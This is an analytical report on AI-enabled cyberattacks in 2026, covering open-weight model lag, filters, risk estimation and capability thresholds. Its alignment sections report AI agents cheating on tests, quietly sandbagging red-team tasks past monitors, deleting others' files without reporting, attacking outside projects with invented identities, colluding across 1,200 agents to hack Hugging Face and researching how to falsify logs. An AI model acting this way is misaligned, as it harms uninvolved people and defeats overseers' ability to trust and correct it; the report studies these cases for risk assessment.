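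Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power and water companies. It expected many other developers to have models of the same class within six to 12 months, and said that nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

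The US government went further that month and ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to bar foreign nationals from Mythos (Alexander Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Such an order shuts out foreign utilities as well as foreign attackers.

Restricting access to a model probably does the least to stop capable states, which can train their own or try to steal one. It mostly keeps out criminals and amateurs, and only until someone publishes an equally good model.

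### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have estimated this delay by finding the closed model that an open-weight one matches and comparing their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model or level | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, on separate cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, on cyber ranges | Almost 7 months | AISI |
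| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, on new cyber ranges | 4 months | AISI |

In July, AISI's overall estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) is the source of the estimate for GLM-5.3. The lag seems shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models.

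A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI in July illustrates this kind of delay. They tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, shortly before the company published the model's parameters. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 tasks that required models to exploit known flaws, it never achieved the most severe result, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. Zero successes in 41 tasks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

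But Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it was given initial access and told to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark. The institutes had also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what each model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do.

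Three months later, Moonshot had closed much of that gap. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's June models, on three new ranges. According to Alexander Martin, Kimi completed the attack on one small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference. Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost as much, Kimi's cost per success was about $140.

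Neither model could solve Zero Energy, which the two Astra models had solved a week earlier. Adding four to seven months to the date of the Astra result suggests that an open-weight model will solve it between April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### What happened when access widened

GLM-5.3 was the first test of what happens when anyone can download a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how the parameters were used once they were published. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber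 capabilities*, that the model significantly increased what malicious actors could do.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was less worried. In early October he argued that little had visibly changed in the month since the release, and that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". A wave of serious software flaws then strained the specialists who respond to them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one of several steps that must succeed before anyone is harmed.

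If access to a capable model had been the only thing holding attackers back, its release should have led to something much worse than this. Lambert's evidence therefore supports the view that attackers are limited by organisation or motive. The evidence is still weak, though, because a large attack could have become much more likely and still not have happened within three months.

### What defenders can do with a few months

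Software companies conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that is sooner, so that users have time to update (Anthropic). If each flaw took the full 90 days, only those that defenders found in the first 30 days of a four-month head start would become public before attackers had a comparable model. A seven-month head start would extend that period to about 120 days.

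The power and water companies that joined Project Glasswing in June had less time, about three months, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 around the end of August.

Finding flaws is also quicker than dealing with them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing them. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws in the programme's first status report had been fixed, and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to judge its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's public records with its claim of 421 fixes, although it still considered such tools very valuable. Even if the claim is right, 421 is small compared with 10,000, though the two counts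 may cover different software.

A published fix protects only those who have installed it, and Epoch AI's browser experiment succeeded because of the delay between publication and installation. That delay may be days for an office computer, but a water company can't easily interrupt its equipment to update it, and may take much longer than the head start of four to seven months. In that time, it can take more basic steps that don't require access to Mythos. It can remove unnecessary connections between its equipment and the internet, keep IT and OT apart, and practise running the plant by hand.

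An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on security instead. No single model can be kept from them for long, since its equivalent will be public within months. But each new closed model gives the defenders who can use it another few months' lead, so restricting access is worthwhile if they use that time. Small utilities need the lead most but are the least likely to have access.

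### Is compute a limit or a falling price?

One argument that compute limits attackers is that hard tasks are expensive and a large campaign includes many tasks. A hundred long operations, including failures, would cost more than most criminal groups could raise. An attacker would also have to get that much computing from somebody, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The owners might notice if a customer with no obvious business ordered so much of it.

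The opposing view is that this limit is only a matter of price, and the price is falling. AISI notes that token budgets that were once prohibitive become affordable as tokens get cheaper. Each year, the world adds AI computing capacity about 2.5 times as fast as the year before. If the price of a given amount of work halved annually, the $2.2 million campaign would cost $550,000 after two years, well within an OC3 budget.

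How much a falling price helps an attacker depends on the task. If a model can already do the task, a falling price soon removes the barrier. If the task is at the edge of the model's ability, halving the price only lets an attacker buy twice as many tokens, which adds 5.4 percentage points in AISI's illustration. Better models add much more, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models on Zero Energy showed. An attacker short of money would therefore often do better to wait for the next open-weight model than to buy more tokens for the present one.

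For an AI system acting alone, falling computing prices matter less than who controls the hardware. The system may need only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, but it has no income or bank account, and the owner of any machine it runs on can shut it down. So it would have to hide its activity from that owner as well as from its target.

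## Would the model do what the attacker wants?

An attacker who can afford a capable model still needs it to cooperate. Alignment, which is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers or the person directing it intend, matters in three ways. The model may refuse. It may agree but then cheat, misreport its results or stray from the task. Or it may cause harm that nobody asked for, so there can be a victim without a human attacker.

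### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. Many also run separate programs, called filters, that check requests and responses and block or divert any that look dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its filters sent some requests to a weaker model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, comes without these filters. Security staff often ask the same questions as attackers, so a filter that stopped every attacker would also hinder defenders.

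Some evidence suggests that filters work, but a deliberate attacker may be able to get past them or avoid them. In September, Anthropic replayed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests run without filters, and found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three. The models in those incidents were not trying to get past a filter, as a deliberate attacker would. UK AISI reported in February that testers had overcome even the strongest safeguards, and anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without filters. The intruder who robbed the Mexican government bodies and the Chinese group that targeted about 30 organisations both got Claude to do a great deal of work that it was supposed to refuse.

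Filters are probably a bigger obstacle to a long operation than to a short one. If a filter flags one in 200 of an attacker's requests, an attacker who makes ten requests has a 95% chance of never being flagged, but one who makes 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. A flag only helps if the developer acts on it, and Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the Chinese campaign. That is too slow to stop a quick theft, but it would be fast enough to interrupt six months of preparation.

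For refusals to work, every capable model the attacker can get also has to refuse. If ten developers sold equally good models, and each model independently had a 90% chance of refusing the attacker, the chance that all ten refused would be only 35%.

### Cheating and false reports

Once a model has agreed to help, the attacker has to rely on its work, which is risky because models sometimes cheat. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026, though this doesn't mean that every model cheated on every task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the same month, gives a better idea of how often models cheat. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but some of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without them, the average pass rate was 26.1%,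 so cheating made the score about 1.6 times as high.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning than before it.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures cheating on ordinary tasks rather than hacking. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

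The table shows some of the rates, several of them from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column applies each rate to an operation with fifty independent tasks, assuming the model would cheat as often on those.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of no cheating in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 67% |
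| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Under 0.1% |

A model that cheats harms an attacker in the same way it harms an honest user, by making an unfinished task look finished. The honest user can usually inspect the result, ask a colleague or run the program again, but these checks are much harder for an attacker working against dozens of distant sites. An agent that deletes something it shouldn't, and doesn't mention it, could also alert the victim months too early.

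A model that is willing to break rules may sometimes be more useful to an attacker, since breaking into a system means finding a way in that its owner didn't intend. But this helps only if the model still follows the attacker's rules while breaking the victim's, and these results don't suggest that cheating models make that distinction.

Attackers therefore have to choose between a fairly honest assistant that is supervised and a less honest one they can run in private. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models on their own servers and can filter and watch what users do. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which anyone can run unobserved, were among those that cheated most.

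This trade-off may not last. Companies that sell AI agents want them to stop cheating, because customers won't pay for work they can't trust. If open-weight models become as reliable as today's closed ones, attackers will benefit too.

A model might also hold back without saying so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). This would be worse for an attacker than an open refusal, because the attacker might not know to try another model. But OpenAI's staff were doing legitimate work, so defenders can't count on a model to hold back only for attackers.

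### The incident at the UK institute in July 2026

The best-documented case of harm that nobody requested happened during a routine test. In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, found that an agent had been acting against real people on the internet, and shut everything down within about an hour.

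UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did not in their combined 44 runs.

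In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, the volunteer or employee who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026)).

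The test conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' cyber filters, as it normally did in such tests. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went out of scope.

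In August, UK AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, and in October its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated that there had been none. But the institute also wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being careful.

The incident also shows why such a model would be a poor tool for a covert attack. AISI discovered the problem because the agent did something conspicuous that its task did not require, and the maintainer also became suspicious. A model that starts conflicts with strangers on its own initiative could expose an attacker who is trying to stay hidden for six months.

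### What the model knew

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, better instructions might be enough to prevent a repetition. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes on its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

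After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task instead of asking, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when they added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in three of 25 runs.

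The researchers also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was not real, and listed 15 kinds of bad argument. One was that the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

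Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards saying this, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Some of Anthropic's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would have missed the most serious of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did much better.

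### How other models behaved

In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported a test of whether OpenAI's new model would do something similar. The actions were simulated, and the cyber filters were off. Astra had only been asked to complete a cybersecurity exercise, but it carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

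Clearer instructions made completed attacks much less common. On the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. Astra also often asked for permission first. The only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the 29.2% figure is a better guide to unattended agents than to supervised ones.

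Järviniemi and colleagues later published results for eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Their figure for Astra is slightly higher than the September one.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the full attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
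| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to read the low scores. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might attempt one, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

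Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, and the company and AISI disagree about why (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). Anthropic credits better training, and has some evidence that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning. AISI points out that the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which may have made them behave better. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real.

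The choice of scenario may matter even more. In Anthropic's simulation, where a model could succeed only by breaking the rules, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted in seriously harmful ways about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. When two reasonable tests differ by a factor of 30 to 100, neither can be used to predict how often a model would misbehave in a new situation. Anthropic also judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's in tests before release, but Opus 4.8 attacked far less often in AISI's scenarios.

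### Incidents that did affect outsiders

Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. A third model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

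In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack, which lasted several days. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and they did so mainly to learn how an automated test scored their work so that they could cheat on it.

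The agents' teamwork also casts doubt on the idea that AI agents cooperate too poorly to carry out a large attack. Together they reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. That is much better teamwork than software tests with pairs of agents would suggest. But the agents chose the project themselves, so this doesn't show that they would cooperate as well on an attacker's project. They also did extensive research on how to falsify the records of what they had done, which would alarm an attacker as much as it alarmed OpenAI.

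All of this happened during tests, mostly with filters off. Anthropic (2026) mentions a smaller case from ordinary use. A software maintainer rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

None of these models tried to cut off a public service. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The Hugging Face attack also began with an assigned task. A model that will do almost anything to finish an exercise might damage a plant in its way, and even that could be dangerous between hostile states. But it would have no reason to keep the power off for a week, because that would not help it finish the exercise.

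### Which attackers alignment would stop

Refusals hinder states the least. They can use their own models, and the Chinese group got an American model to do most of its tactical work anyway. Unreliable models are a nuisance to states, but they have the staff to check the models' work.

Refusals mostly delay an experienced criminal group. Filters limit its use of the newest closed models to some extent, but only until an open-weight model catches up, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with Mythos 5 on some of AISI's ranges. The open-weight model may cheat more. The group can handle that by checking results and keeping each task short, but it then loses some of the speed that made AI attractive.

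Amateur attackers have the most trouble with alignment. The models reliable enough to make up for an amateur's lack of skill are mostly the ones with the best filters, and amateurs can't easily tell whether a less reliable model's report of its work is accurate. Alignment may currently be a bottleneck for them, but a temporary one, because it depends on open-weight models staying less trustworthy than closed ones.

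An AI system acting alone has no human attacker to refuse, so whether an attack happens depends on its own conduct. Alignment matters more in this case than in any of the others, and the evidence about it is also the most mixed. Mythos 5 could write that an attack would hurt a real person and then continue the attack, so training a model to recognise harm is not enough. The July incident ended without harm because a maintainer said no and AISI's staff noticed odd traffic. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors would probably have stopped the company's own incidents, but they work only while the model is running on a system that somebody is watching.

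## How are these requirements turned into risk estimates and warning thresholds?

The developer of a new model has to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards, before anyone knows how attackers would use it. Test scores don't settle this because they measure ability, and the developer is worried about harm. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published risk models connect ability to harm. Google DeepMind has tried to connect them by looking for the parts of an attack that AI would make much cheaper. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimates expected damage in dollars. Companies and lawmakers mostly set thresholds instead, and require more safeguards once a model crosses one.

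### Where AI would save attackers the most

Google DeepMind's method comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other data on past incidents. They picked seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and divided each into stages. They then used incident timelines and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble.

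Rodriguez and colleagues focus on how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. Some stages have taken months of expert work, which has kept complex attacks out of reach for groups without much money. If an operation costs $100,000 and one stage accounts for $70,000 of that, an AI model that halves the cost of that stage saves the attacker $35,000. Halving the cost of a $5,000 stage saves only $2,500, even if the model performs impressively in tests of that stage. The researchers propose tracking these savings the way economists track inflation, by repricing a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

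Their test results are now dated. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished exercises, and the researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. The model solved 40% of the exercises in evading detection and similar skills, but only about 6% of those in exploiting flaws. That order has since reversed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better at attacking networks than at evading detection. The exercises differ, but the bottleneck has evidently moved, so a list of bottlenecks needs frequent updating.

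The method is less suited to large attacks on infrastructure. None of the seven types is specifically about disrupting industrial equipment. The method also works best when one stage accounts for most of the difficulty, but in GovAI's grid scenario the main difficulty is making many operations work together, which isn't a stage of any one of them. Turning a cost saving into a risk estimate also requires estimating how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

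### Multiplying four factors

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the damage itself in their December 2025 report for SaferAI. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The result is the expected damage per year. With invented round numbers, it works like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With every factor doubled |
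|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $3.2 billion |

Expected damage rises 16-fold even though no factor more than doubles. Someone who looked at each factor separately might not find any of the changes alarming.

Expected damage is an average, and the damage in most years would be far from it. In the first column, there is an 82% chance that no attack succeeds in a given year, while in the second there is an 80% chance that at least one does. The same average can also describe very different problems. A thousand criminals who each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and steal $100,000 each time also cause $200 million of damage a year, but a government would prepare for them differently than for a billion-dollar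 blackout. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds some amount. Their method isn't designed to estimate that, and they note that people find it hard to judge rare, extreme events intuitively.

Each attack consists of several steps that must all succeed. The researchers estimate the chance of each step given that the one before it worked, then multiply these estimates to get the attack's overall chance of success. This method ignores partial success, such as an intrusion that reaches its goal but leaves evidence behind.

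To find out what AI adds, Murray and colleagues first used incident records and expert review to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from it. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular test problem, with harder problems representing more capable AI. The problems came from two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 flaws from real software. Because each estimate came with a range, the researchers repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible results.

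### What the nine risk models found

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for one kind of attacker and target. They compared expected damage without AI to expected damage with the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and payment fraud | Higher (the largest increase) |
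| OC2 | Data theft | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing and selling access | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading websites and services | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware, smaller companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware, large companies | Lower |
| OC4 | Disruption, small infrastructure | Higher |
| OC4 | Disruption, large infrastructure | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

AI therefore increased expected damage in seven of the nine. No single factor drove the increases, and AI didn't consistently help amateurs more than experts, or experts more than amateurs. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, partly because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught.

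The two decreases are odd, since an attacker who finds AI unhelpful can choose not to use it. One explanation in the report is that 2025 tools sometimes misled their users and slowed them down. The other is a side effect of the method. If a successful attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. An estimator who replaces that range with a flat $1.5 million has raised the most likely cost by half but cut the average nearly in half. Murray and colleagues found some of their estimators had narrowed the ranges like this, so the decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

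The infrastructure results are more informative. For large facilities, the estimators thought that the AI of 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve everything in the benchmarks probably could. As AI improved, the estimated number of attackers going after large facilities rose relative to the number going after small ones, a possible sign of target uplift. But the estimated number of successful attacks rose less at large facilities than at small ones.

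Neither infrastructure model describes a catastrophe on the scale of GovAI's scenario. In the larger one, about a million customers lose power. At 2.5 people per customer, that is about 2.5 million people, compared with 100 million in GovAI's scenario. The attacker in the larger model is a state-level group that wants to cause billions of dollars of losses without provoking all-out retaliation, so the model already includes some of the restraint emphasised by analysts who study attackers' motives.

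Both models also start with attackers who are already capable. Murray and colleagues left out amateurs attacking infrastructure because they considered it unrealistic, and they acknowledge that their method has trouble with attacks that don't yet happen. If no amateurs attack power stations today, the first factor is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. Someone would have to guess how many amateurs would start. The results are therefore little help in judging the skill argument's main prediction, that AI will create attackers who don't exist now.

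### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine risk models, the one for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then made a final set. Each had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight models, including the two on infrastructure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human specialist checked its estimates for implausible figures.

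Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities of success were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

Three of the four factors are quantities, so these gaps multiply. If the simulated experts' estimates were 70% lower on all three, their total would be 2.7% of the humans' total. The $3.2 billion in the invented example would become $86 million, less than the $200 million expected without any AI. The actual gap wasn't necessarily that wide, but Murray and colleagues found that the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

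The human estimates may be wrong. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be. Experts should have been less confident when their guesses were far from the group's average, but this link was weak for some of them. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder problem, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, as might be expected when one AI model plays all five.

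If the humans were more accurate, the infrastructure results are probably too low. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the numbers are more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

### Has AI outgrown the benchmarks?

Murray and colleagues also estimated the expected damage in a "saturated" case, in which AI reliably solves every problem in both benchmarks, and found it significantly higher than with 2025 AI. At the start of 2026, AI was still some way from that level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models available by the end of January on Cybench. The models solved easy and moderately hard problems quickly, but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or a difficult analysis of how a program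 works.

It is probably close now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into working exploits. Cybench and BountyBench are different tests, but a model that can do this should be able to solve most of their problems.

The higher estimate depends on the method's assumptions that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For the newest closed models, that factor could be well below one, but it would rise as open-weight models caught up.

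A saturated benchmark also can't measure further progress, because a much better model would get the same perfect score and so the same risk estimate. Cybench and BountyBench don't test knowledge of industrial equipment or the ability to coordinate attacks on many sites, so an infrastructure estimate tied to them could reach its maximum while AI still lacked the abilities that a large attack needs most. Benchmarks that measured those abilities would improve the infrastructure estimates more than a larger panel of experts would.

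### Thresholds based on ability

A capability threshold avoids most of this arithmetic. A developer decides in advance which safeguards a model will need if it has a particular capability, then tests whether the model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the High level includes models that could meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

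OpenAI has now applied the Critical level once. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It treated this doubt as enough reason to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, development would have continued under the old rules for another 25 days.

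After Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and strengthened its protections. It then judged the protections sufficient and went ahead with the release, planning to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

So the decision to release depended less on the threshold than on whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder to test. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten requests would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters and account monitoring.

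OpenAI also tested Astra's own conduct, with reassuring results. It gave models very hard or impossible exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. Later that month, Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's simulations of attacks on outside software projects. The two tests measured different kinds of misconduct, so both results may be accurate. But a company judging whether a Critical model is safe enough could reach either conclusion, depending on which test it ran.

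Murray and colleagues object to ability thresholds in general. Since nobody has measured the risk, it is impossible to tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Thresholds also treat each ability separately, although the danger may come from a combination of them. Murray and colleagues would like regulators to be able to set limits based on expected harm.

This is a good criticism, but their alternative isn't ready to replace thresholds. OpenAI could check whether Astra had found an unknown flaw, because the flaw either existed or didn't. It had no such way to check an estimate of annual damage. If a regulator prohibited any model that added more than $1 billion a year of expected damage, it would block a release based on the invented estimate of $3.2 billion, but allow the same release if a panel estimated every quantity to be 70% lower.

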